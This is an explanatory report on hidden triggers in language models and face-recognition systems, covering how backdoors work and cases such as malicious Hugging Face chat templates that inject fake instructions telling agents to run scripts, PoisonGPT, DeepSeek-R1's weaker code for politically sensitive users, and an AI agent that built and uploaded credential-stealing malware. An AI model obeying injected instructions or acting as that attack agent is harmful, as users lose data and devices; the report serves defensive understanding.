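# Backdoors in text models and face authentication: how real the risk of hidden triggers is in deployed systems

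## How a hidden trigger works in a text model and in a face check

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. The trigger can be a phrase, a writing style, a pattern of pixels or an object that someone wears in front of a camera. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour it causes. A toxicity filter with a backdoor might rate an abusive comment as harmless when the comment contains the trigger phrase. A face check with a backdoor might accept a stranger as a member of staff when the stranger wears the trigger object.

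Training a model is expensive, so many organisations hire someone else to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a backdoor could get in either way. Their best-known example is a street-sign classifier that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a certain sticker on them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credit BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They also note concurrent work by Chen and colleagues, who used a pair of glasses as one of their triggers.

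### A rule with two branches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding backdoors in language models, write the definition as a conditional rule. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. The probability that the model produces y is then

p(y | x) = target(y | x) if x contains T, and baseline(y | x) otherwise.

"Baseline" is the model's ordinary behaviour and "target" is the behaviour the attacker wants.

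This rule is spread across the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers a neural network uses in its calculations, so nobody reading the model's files would find it spelled out. To illustrate how this can happen, Gu and colleagues describe two networks that receive the same image. One classifies it and the other only detects the trigger. A final layer passes on the first network's answer unless the second has found the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's choice. An attacker who must deliver weights for an architecture the customer has fixed cannot add a second network, so they have to train one set of weights to do both jobs.

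Trained models don't follow the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an incomplete trigger often sets off the backdoor too. In some models, a single token from the trigger (a word or a piece of a word) was enough.

### The two numbers an attacker wants high

The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs both to be high, because a backdoor with a low success rate is unreliable and a customer will reject a model with low clean accuracy before deploying it.

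Gu and colleagues include the second condition in their account of the attack. The customer accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on a validation set that the attacker never sees. Ordinary images test only the baseline branch, so even a validation set of 10,000 of them would leave the target branch untested. The backdoored street-sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues also cite an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues, which corrupted 10% of the training data and made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, an error that any validation set containing that class would have exposed.

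An attack success rate means little without the same measurement on a clean model, because a toxicity filter that misses one abusive comment in ten has a "success rate" of 10% before anyone has tampered with it. The rate also depends on what counts as success. A targeted attack must make the model give one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US network to read Swedish signs, it performed 25% worse on average with the trigger in the image. This untargeted effect is much weaker than a reliable swap of two labels, but it means that a company that downloads a model and retrains it on its own clean data cannot assume the backdoor is gone.

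A backdoor's success can also be harder to measure in a language model, because the output is open-ended. Successes are easy to count if the backdoor produces one fixed sentence, but if it produces subtly insecure code, somebody has to judge each answer.

### How a text model is put together

The simplest text models are classifiers, such as toxicity filters. A classifier takes in text and outputs a label or a score, and the surrounding software acts on it. A chatbot or an agent has more layers, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

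Developers of large models first scrape text from many internet sources, so they control which pages they collect but not what those pages contain. Pre-training on this text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers that people have written or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The original developer may do this fine-tuning. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, a company may also fine-tune it for customer service, or a hobbyist may fine-tune it and upload the result for others to use.

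A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, which *Chat templates*, a guide from the company Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, calls the critical insight for understanding such models. A small program called the chat template therefore turns the separate messages from user and assistant into one stretch of text. It comes with the model because, as Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains, different models expect very different formats.

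Few users look at a model's chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how the template is stored in GGUF, a format that packs a language model into a single file. The file contains a header, metadata that includes the template, and the weights. The software that runs the model loads the template automatically, so anyone who can edit the file can change the template without access to training.

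The application is the last layer. Its developer writes a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and may connect the model to a collection of documents. In an agent, the developer also lets the model call tools, for instance to browse the web or run commands. Application developers control this layer but often none of the earlier ones. Tools make a backdoor more dangerous because the model's bad output can lead to actions as well as bad answers.

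### How a face check works

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") by Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describes a modern face recognition system as a chain of components, three of which are separate neural networks.

1. The face detector finds the face in the camera image. It outputs a box around the face and the positions of a few landmarks, such as the eyes.
2. Alignment uses the landmarks to crop and rotate the picture, so that the eyes end up in the same place every time. This is plain geometry and needs no neural network.
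3. The antispoofer, also called a liveness check, scores whether the picture shows a live face or a photo, screen or mask. The system rejects faces that score too low.
4. The feature extractor turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the systems that Le Roux and colleagues tested) that represents the face.
5. The matcher measures the distance between this embedding and a stored one. If the distance is no greater than a fixed threshold, the two faces match.

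Enrolment, the step at which a person first registers, runs through the same chain and stores the embedding at the end.

The people who enrol do not normally appear in the extractor's training data. The extractor learns to place pictures of the same person close together in the embedding space and pictures of different people far apart, and this carries over to faces outside the training set. An attacker therefore has no output labelled with an employee's name to target, as they would have a "speed limit" output in a street-sign classifier. Instead, a backdoor can reserve a region of the embedding space for the trigger, so that the extractor places any face wearing it there.

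Le Roux and colleagues concentrate on the all-to-one attack, in which an insider enrols while wearing the trigger. From then on, anyone wearing that trigger can authenticate as the insider. They distinguish this from a one-to-one attack, which ties one attacker to one specific victim, and from a master face attack, in which a triggered face matches many people who enrolled normally. The master face attack would be the most worrying of the three if it worked well, because it would need no insider.

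A triggered face has to get through the whole chain, and a backdoor that works on an extractor in isolation may fail because the antispoofer rejects the picture first. Le Roux and colleagues therefore define a survival rate, the share of triggered attempts that pass every stage. They calculate it by multiplying the rates for the three networks, each measured on what the previous stage let through. If the detector finds 95% of triggered faces, the antispoofer passes 80% of those and the extractor produces a match for 90% of the rest, the survival rate is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68%. (These figures are invented.)

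### Thresholds, and one face against many

Face recognition is used for two tasks. In one-to-one authentication, a person claims an identity, say by presenting a staff card, and the system compares the new embedding with the one on record for that person. In one-to-many identification, the person claims no identity, so the system compares the new embedding with those of everyone enrolled.

The false acceptance and false rejection rates both depend on the threshold. Suppose a company tests a one-to-one check with 100,000 attempts by impostors and 1,000 by rightful users. At a strict threshold, the check accepts 10 impostors, or 1 in 10,000, and rejects 40 rightful users, or 4%. Staff complain, so the company loosens the threshold without changing the model. The check now rejects only 15 rightful users, or 1.5%, but accepts 100 impostors, or 1 in 1,000.

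These numbers are also made up, but the strict setting would satisfy NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines require a false match rate (how often different people are wrongly matched) of at most 1 in 10,000 and recommend that fewer than 5% of same-person comparisons fail. The loose setting would have met only the older limit of 1 in 1,000, which NIST has since tightened, as Biometric Update reported.

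This kind of test counts how often the system confuses impostors with somebody else when they present their own faces and don't try to imitate anyone. NIST states that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, and gives this as one reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator. A backdoored extractor could pass with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and still accept nearly every stranger who wears the trigger, because nobody in the test wears it. A backdoored sign classifier passes its validation test for the same reason.

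In a one-to-many search, each enrolled person adds another chance of a false match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) treats the false positive rate of a search as depending on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. If every comparison had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a search through 10,000 people would produce at least one about 63% of the time. Identification systems therefore need far stricter thresholds than one-to-one checks. In these systems, an all-to-one attacker also doesn't have to claim the insider's identity, because the search reaches the insider's record anyway.

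### Where a backdoor can enter

| Entry point | Text model | Face check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages, fine-tuning examples, human feedback | Images and their labels, for any of the three networks |
| Weights | A downloaded model, or one from a training contractor | A detector, antispoofer or extractor from an outside supplier |
| Accompanying files | The chat template | Alignment and matching code, where tampering is closer to ordinary software sabotage |
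| Enrolled faces | Does not apply | An insider's record, made while wearing the trigger |

Backdoor attacks differ greatly in the access they require. Data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend, may require no contact with the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention an attacker who plants text in web documents that a developer might later collect, and a user who includes poisoned data by accident. Someone who trains the model for the customer has far more freedom. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the malicious trainer may change the data and the training procedure, or set the weights by hand.

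Enrolment is different because a triggered record does little unless one of the system's networks already has a backdoor, in which case the record completes an all-to-one attack. Someone who overwrites a stored embedding with their own is tampering with the database, which involves no trigger. A record may also change after enrolment, because NIST allows systems to update stored face templates with images from later logins to keep up with changes in a person's appearance. An operator who supervises enrolment closely should know whether the system does this.

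### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

Adversarial examples are the attack most similar to backdoors, but they involve no tampering with the model. The attacker changes the input to exploit the model's existing errors, which Gu and colleagues liken to "bugs in non-malicious models". Other researchers had already made stickers that caused an unmodified network to misread stop signs, but the network's weaknesses determined the pattern. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sticker and can pick one that nobody would notice.

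In face recognition, a backdoor and an attack on a clean extractor can be hard to tell apart from outside. Le Roux and colleagues include an attack in which an insider enrols wearing a specially computed mask pattern, and others later wear the same pattern to pass as the insider. This looks just like an all-to-one backdoor, but the extractor is clean. The difference matters because replacing a suspect extractor with a trusted copy removes a backdoor but doesn't stop the mask attack.

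Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. Having to reach the system twice makes the attack harder. The second step is easier with text models, because the trigger can be a word that ordinary users will type on their own.

Prompt injection needs no access to the model or its files. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in a web page or document that an application later passes to the model. This works against untampered models. A tampered chat template falls between prompt injection and a backdoor in the weights, because it leaves the weights clean and changes the text that reaches them. It still counts as a backdoor, since the hidden behaviour comes with the model and stays dormant until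 the trigger appears.

Malware inside a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the model's weights, though the two are delivered in similar ways and are easy to confuse. In a February 2026 account of its work on backdoor detection, Microsoft separates them by what the attacker has changed. Malware is malicious code, and loading the file may be enough to run it on the host computer. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for those scanners to find.

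In a presentation attack on a face check, someone shows the camera a photo, a replayed video or a mask of another person. The antispoofer is meant to stop this. In camera injection, the attacker feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's own, so there is no physical object to detect. Defences against injection check whether the images come from a genuine sensor. NIST has separate provisions for the two attacks. A European specification listed by iTeh Standards, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection but not the testing of presentation attacks.

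Either attack can carry a trigger. A printed photo of an employee is an ordinary presentation attack, and a sound antispoofer should reject it. If the antispoofer has a backdoor and the print includes the trigger, it accepts the same photo as a live face. A laboratory could test this antispoofer with a thousand ordinary prints and have no reason to fail it, because it would still reject prints without the trigger.

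## Hidden triggers found in text models that people were using

Researchers have put many backdoors into their own text models. Public cases in models that other people could download or talk to are rarer, and only some of them were attacks. In November 2026, two Hugging Face accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, published models with malicious chat templates. PoisonGPT was a security company's demonstration in 2023. In 2025, certain words seemed to work like triggers in DeepSeek-R1 and possibly in Grok 4, with no sign that anyone had planned it.

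| Case | What carried the behaviour | What set it off | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| timdedid, 2026 | Chat template | A phrase in the user's message | Malicious |
| Mir2k, 2026 | Chat template, plus a trojan in the same file | Nothing in particular: it affected every reply once the template had changed | Malicious |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Weights | A question about the first moon landing | Demonstration |
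| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Weights | Politically sensitive words in the system prompt | Apparently accidental |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unknown | Reportedly, a jailbreaker's name | Unknown |

### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that five were malicious and that Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them by the next day.

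The search was narrower than the figure of 3.27 million suggests, because only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, which carry the chat template alongside the weights. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a summary on a Japanese site about models that people run on their own machines, reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them and read only the beginning and end of the GGUF files. Malspark then reviewed the suspicious repositories by hand and set aside those that looked like security tests or research samples. That left five, or about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories. Another reviewer might have separated attacks from research differently, and the count leaves out any bad template the scanner missed.

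Three of the five came from timdedid. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that they were uploaded on 21 and 22 November and were identical copies of a small Qwen model, marketed to people who work in security. If the user's latest message contains a certain phrase, the models' template adds a fake system instruction to the model's input, telling an agent to download and run a script. The user doesn't see this in the chat window. Many harmless questions contain the phrase, so the attacker could rely on users to trigger the backdoor unknowingly.

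This is a trigger in the strict sense, since the template works normally on messages without the phrase. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* had already measured the same pattern in the laboratory. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article that checked some of Malspark's findings, points out that the attack works only if the model obeys the fake instruction and the agent has permission to run the command. An ordinary chatbot with no tools could not run it. Malspark could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

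The account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows trojan attached after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio never read that part of the file, so the models loaded and answered normally. The templates were clean at first. On 26 November the account replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Running that command on a Windows computer would unpack and start the trojan, but loading the model alone would not.

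Malspark found that the trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The Mir2k models had no trigger in the strict sense, because the new template acted on every reply, whatever the user wrote. The problem appeared only after a delay, so someone who vetted one of the models on 24 November would have seen nothing wrong in its answers, but the new version would have included the strange command in its first reply two days later. The date made no difference with the timdedid models, but a tester who didn't use the phrase, or who ran the model without tools, could easily have missed the problem.

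Neither campaign relied on changing the weights, so the attackers needed only an account from which to publish the files. This also makes the attacks easy to undo, unlike a backdoor in the weights. Replacing the template with a clean one removes the hidden instructions, and Malspark released a free tool that can remove the trojan from the file without changing the weights.

It is hard to doubt that Mir2k meant harm, given what the trojan does. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon, presumably to fill them when demand was highest. The evidence that timdedid meant harm is a little weaker because the script is missing. Still, ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes the website that hosted the script as compromised, and the fake instruction told the agent to run the script in a hidden window.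 A researcher demonstrating the risk would have had little reason to use a compromised website or hide the window. ThreatRoundup links neither account to any known group.

### Downloads, victims and the takedown

Düzgün's title calls the downloads "victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads and the three timdedid copies for the other 482. The total had risen quickly from 1,502 on the day of the scan, and Faisal cites an independent check that put it at 2,807 on 28 November.

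Several things had to happen between a download and an infection. A Mir2k user had to have a version from after the template change, be running Windows, and copy the command from the model's answer and run it. Files downloaded before 26 November contain the trojan but not the instruction that would lead anyone to start it. A timdedid user had to have an agent with permission to run commands. KIberblick concludes that the number of infected computers is unknown, and there is no good way to estimate it from the download counter.

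Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected, but the true number could be higher because a company may download a model once and put it on a server that many employees use.

Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. The next day, KIberblick confirmed through Hugging Face's interface that they were disabled. It also found a copy of the timdedid model still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick did not download the copy, but the copy's hash (a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) matched that of the malicious file in Malspark's analysis. Disabling the repositories therefore left the model available elsewhere and did not affect copies already on people's computers.

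Hugging Face had not officially confirmed Malspark's findings when Local Model Watch wrote about them on 29 November, so Local Model Watch labelled its article unconfirmed. The takedown and the matching hash support the central claim that the files existed and were malicious. Malspark is still the only source for what the trojan can do.

All five repositories advertised models as "uncensored" or something similar, meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the platform in July 2026, so the label alone was little help in telling whether a file contained malware. Virus scanners didn't help much either. Faisal reports that they raised no alert on the live files in Malspark's tests. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, notes that the platform scans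 only files under 2 GB for viruses, which excludes many language models.

Users can protect themselves more reliably by changing how they run the model. The common programs for running GGUF files let users replace the uploader's template with a separate one that someone has reviewed. KIberblick also recommends recording a model's exact version and hash after checking it, and checking every new version again. That would have caught the swap in the Mir2k models, provided somebody looked at the new template. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, so a team that approved a timdedid model on its first day would have kept using a malicious file whose hash never changed.

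### Ordinary malware in model repositories

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a campaign on Hugging Face that the security company JFrog reported two days before Malspark's scan. A new account published what looked like a version of a Llama model, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials instead of working weights. Anyone who loaded it with a setting that lets a repository run its own code would have started the program before the computer read any weights, so the attack did not depend on a model's behaviour.

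JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built for attacks had made and uploaded the files. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine, and the malware sent the agent's access key and database password to a public page. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

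The program has no trigger and does the same thing to everyone who loads the files in a vulnerable way. The files also included a malicious chat template designed to break out of the software that processes it and run code on the computer. Processing templates in a restricted environment blocks this JFrog kind of attack. It doesn't block the Mir2k and timdedid templates in Malspark's cases, because they only add text to a conversation, which is what a chat template is for.

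Ordinary malware has also had much higher download counts. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool that had more than 200,000 recorded downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May 2026. The copy contained a program that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer warned that the attackers may have inflated the count, since most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository looked automatically generated. This is another reason to be careful with the 2,428 downloads in Malspark's report, although nobody has suggested that Mir2k or timdedid faked theirs.

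Older scans also make it hard to tell attackers from researchers. JFrog once flagged around 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, about a fifth of which opened a connection that could give an outsider remote access to the user's computer. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that JFrog acknowledged other security researchers might have uploaded some of them.

### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT is the best-known case of someone publishing a text model with deliberately altered weights. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

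Huynh and Hardouin argued that standard tests would not catch such a model. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because ToxiGen isn't designed to test facts about the moon. The result shows that the edit barely changed performance on unrelated material, but not that a benchmark of historical facts would have missed the error.

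Whether PoisonGPT counts as a backdoor is debatable. It gives its false answer only when someone raises a particular subject, so it has something like a trigger. But an attacker could use that trigger only to make the model repeat one mistake about the same subject, and any user who asked the question would see the false answer too.

Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads of the model before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page had warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not reveal the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it, and that it was unlikely anyone had used it in a real product. The company had not told Hugging Face before uploading the model.

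Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, did reply in this case, saying that intentionally deceptive content broke the company's rules. She called Mithril's framing an advertisement, which was fair, since Mithril was promoting its own product for proving where a model comes from. But she agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue, and that the best available methods of examining a model could miss critical parts of its behaviour.

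PoisonGPT shows that in 2023 someone could publish a model with a falsehood built into its weights on a major platform. It is much weaker evidence of how well the platform defends against an attacker who stays quiet, because Hugging Face acted after Mithril publicly announced what it had done.

### Political words and DeepSeek-R1's code

The DeepSeek case is stranger because there is fairly good evidence of a trigger-like effect but almost none of a planted backdoor. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write code for 50 tasks. It then repeated the tasks with a few extra words in the system prompt, irrelevant to the tasks, that said who the code was for or where they were based.

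Without trigger words, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the relative increase is 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

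CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of words and sent each task five times with each one, which gave 250 answers per combination. The Tibet prompt produced 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Some of that difference could be luck. Even if none of the words mattered, testing 120 combinations against a baseline at the usual 5% level would flag about six, and CrowdStrike does not mention a correction for this. However, the affected subjects are the ones anyone would have guessed beforehand, which is unlikely to happen by luck and is more persuasive than the Tibet figure on its own.

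The scoring adds some uncertainty because another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. CrowdStrike compared its judgments with a human reviewer's on a sample of 85 answers and found it 91% accurate, so its error rate is about as large as the effect. These errors would distort the comparison only if the judge made different mistakes on code written for politically sensitive clients. That is possible, but the study contains no evidence of it.

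A second finding is easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these refusals, the model planned the task in detail in its written reasoning, then declined to help in a one-sentence answer. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without the filters of DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals must come from the weights.

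CrowdStrike says it cannot tell why the code got worse, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then have spread to unrelated work, including code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, the insecure code was an unintended side effect of deliberately training the model to refuse political requests.

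CrowdStrike offers the political training only as a possible explanation, and its report includes no reply from DeepSeek. VentureBeat went further, writing that the researchers had proved how DeepSeek was enforcing political requirements and that this created new ways to attack its users.

The size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberate attack. In the Tibet test, nearly three-quarters of the answers were still free of the flaws CrowdStrike was looking for, and an attacker who wanted weak code from a particular group of users would be unlikely to settle for an increase of eight percentage points. The practical risk is still real, because an organisation that works with Uyghurs or in Tibet would get worse code than it would expect from a general benchmark. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. This is good advice for this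 kind of flaw, because the words that trigger it are ones a company already knows it will use.

### A jailbreaker's name and Grok 4

The claims about Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, rest on much less evidence. In 2025 there were reports that the name of a well-known jailbreaker, someone who publishes ways around the safeguards of AI models, was enough to make Grok 4 drop its safeguards. Even without an attack on xAI, the model could plausibly have learned to connect the name with successful jailbreaks if its training data included many posts in which they appeared together.

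But a model that misbehaves after reading the jailbreaker's name might have misbehaved without it. When the security company SplxAI tested Grok 4 without a system prompt, the model leaked restricted data and followed hostile instructions in over 99% of attempts. A trigger could hardly raise that rate. SplxAI also found that basic instructions fixed most of the easy failures, and that Grok consistently refused when given a carefully hardened system prompt. A convincing test would use the hardened prompt and compare responses to the same requests with the jailbreaker's name, with another name and with no name.

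Live search is another innocent explanation. In July 2025, after Grok 4 gave its surname as Hitler, xAI added an instruction to the model's system prompt not to trust outside sources on the web and X about its own identity, behaviour or preferences (Willison, 2025). If search results could affect how the model described itself, a search for a jailbreaker's name might also bring that person's published jailbreaks into the conversation. That would be prompt injection, and switching off search would stop it but would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

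xAI's change dealt with Grok's identity and is not an answer to the reports about the name. Until someone runs the comparison, the Grok 4 case is best treated as an unconfirmed claim.

### No confirmed attack through the weights

None of these cases is a confirmed malicious backdoor in the weights of a text model that people were using. Mithril altered the weights of PoisonGPT but meant it as a demonstration, and the effect in DeepSeek-R1 looks like a side effect of training. The attacks with clear malicious intent, by Mir2k and timdedid, used the template rather than the weights. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted backdoors in the weights of five open-weight models to show how easy it was, but cites only PoisonGPT as an example from outside the laboratory.

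Public reports offer limited reassurance that backdoors in weights are rare. Malspark's scan covered repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights, but it examined only templates and file structure and ran no models, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. A suspicious user can open a malicious template and read it, whereas someone who suspects the weights has to find the input that triggers the backdoor. Public reports would therefore contain more template attacks than weight attacks even if the two were equally common.

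Attackers may also prefer templates because they are easier to change than weights. Mir2k could publish a working model, wait a few days, change the model's behavior with a small edit to the template, and correct that edit nine hours later. To do the same through the weights, it would have had to alter the model and upload new weights for each change.

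## What has been recorded against face authentication

The known attacks on face authentication products have also left the trained model unchanged, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor trained into a deployed system. In the best-documented incidents and demonstrations, the attacker either tampered with the records and software around the model or gave a clean model false images.

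This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies that sell face checks rarely publish their models or the details of a fraud. Outsiders have no equivalent of the public repositories that Malspark scanned for bad chat templates. A login through a working backdoor would also be logged as a normal match with a good score, and few organisations investigate a successful login unless something else goes wrong.

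Research surveys can't fill the gap, because they mostly collect techniques that researchers have tried. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) defines data poisoning, but its introduction to the threats to face verification lists physical spoofs, tiny changes to an image and digitally manipulated faces, all of which change the input, not the model. Companies also lack a shared vocabulary for what they see. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reported that the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo had launched a taxonomy in September to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud.

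Security advisories cover real products but are often very short. The one closest to the face model itself is *CVE-2025-26644*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. In it, Microsoft states that Windows Hello, the biometric login built into Windows, did not adequately detect or handle "adversarial input perturbations", which allowed spoofing by an unauthorised person at the computer. This describes an adversarial example, and nothing in the advisory suggests that anyone had tampered with the model. However, a one-sentence advisory about a backdoor could look much the same, since in both cases the system accepts a face with an odd pattern on it.

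### Swapped faces in Windows Hello for Business

Windows Hello for Business is the version of this login that organisations use in place of passwords. In 2025, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German security company ERNW showed that an administrator of a computer could make one person's face open another person's account. They exchanged the user identities attached to two stored faces, so that each person could log in as the other, according to Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), an article on ERNW's blog. An attacker could also replace a stored face with their own.

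The feature extractor and the matcher worked correctly. They matched the face in front of the camera to the right stored record, but that record now had the wrong name.

The attack works because a face match, unlike a password, gives Windows no secret to use. When someone types a password, Windows uses a hash of it to prove to the company's network who they are. A face match only unlocks a key already on the computer, and that key provides the proof. The stored faces are encrypted, but the computer has to decrypt them without a secret from the user, so everything needed to decrypt them is on the machine. An administrator can therefore read and change the stored faces.

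Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* mentions storing the biometric data in the Trusted Platform Module, the computer's security chip, as a potential fix. Insinuator argues that this would help very little, because Windows would still have to get the data out of the chip without a secret from the user, and an attacker with administrator rights could do the same. This seems right. Deriving the key from the face itself would solve the underlying problem, but Microsoft would have to rebuild much of the system.

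Microsoft already offers a defence called Enhanced Sign-in Security, which runs in a protected layer separate from ordinary Windows and blocks the attack. Not every computer supports it. Osswald told Biometric Update that computers without Intel chips may lack the secure camera sensor it requires. ERNW reported the problem to Microsoft but did not expect a fix, since Microsoft had not fixed similar problems and could point to Enhanced Sign-in Security as a defence.

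Administrator rights are hard to get, and someone who has them already controls the computer. The attack also gives them a colleague's identity on the company network. In ERNW's demonstration, the local administrator's face unlocked the account of a user whose login was also valid on the network. The administrator's own account might not be valid there.

### When a scarf helps someone else log in

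Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which commissioned ERNW's work, published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). Some of the tests resemble a backdoor more closely than the face swap does. SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) reports that the testers enrolled a facial mask and then logged in with it. They also found that if someone enrolled wearing accessories such as a scarf and glasses, the system could accept a different person.

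A clean extractor can produce this result, though from outside it looks much like an all-to-one attack. A scarf and glasses hide much of the face, so the stored embedding contains less information about the person and perhaps more about the accessories. SC Media gives no error rates and doesn't specify whether the second person also wore the accessories. If so, the accessories worked rather like a trigger; otherwise, the stored record was too vague.

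An operator who found such a case in an office would have trouble telling which kind of problem it was. Having the employee enrol again with a bare face would stop the scarf from working either way, so it would not help identify the problem. The operator would have to run the original pictures through a trusted copy of the extractor and check whether they still matched.

The same uncertainty applies to the older and better-known reports from 2017 of a child unlocking a parent's iPhone X. This could happen without a backdoor in the model. The simplest explanation is family resemblance. Another is that the phone updates its stored face as the owner's appearance changes, so a relative who knows the passcode might gradually shift the stored face towards their own.

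### Door terminals from ZKTeco

The security company Kaspersky (2024) found 24 flaws in a ZKTeco door terminal that recognises faces and also accepts QR codes. Other companies sell ZKTeco's hardware under their own names, and customers use such terminals in offices, hospitals, and chemical and nuclear plants.

In the simplest attack, an intruder could bypass the face check by using a fake QR code to make the terminal treat them as the last legitimate user and open the door. Other flaws let an attacker remotely add their own photo to the terminal's database, and the face check would then work as designed and admit them as an enrolled user. An attacker could also steal a legitimate user's photo from the database, print it and hold it up to the camera, though Kaspersky notes that this works only if the owner has turned off the terminal's warmth detection.

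Kaspersky warns that attackers could install a "backdoor" on the terminal, by which it means replacing program files to get back into the device and perhaps the rest of the company's network. This doesn't involve a model learning a trigger. Anyone searching incident reports for face recognition backdoors will find cases like this one and has to read them closely enough to exclude them.

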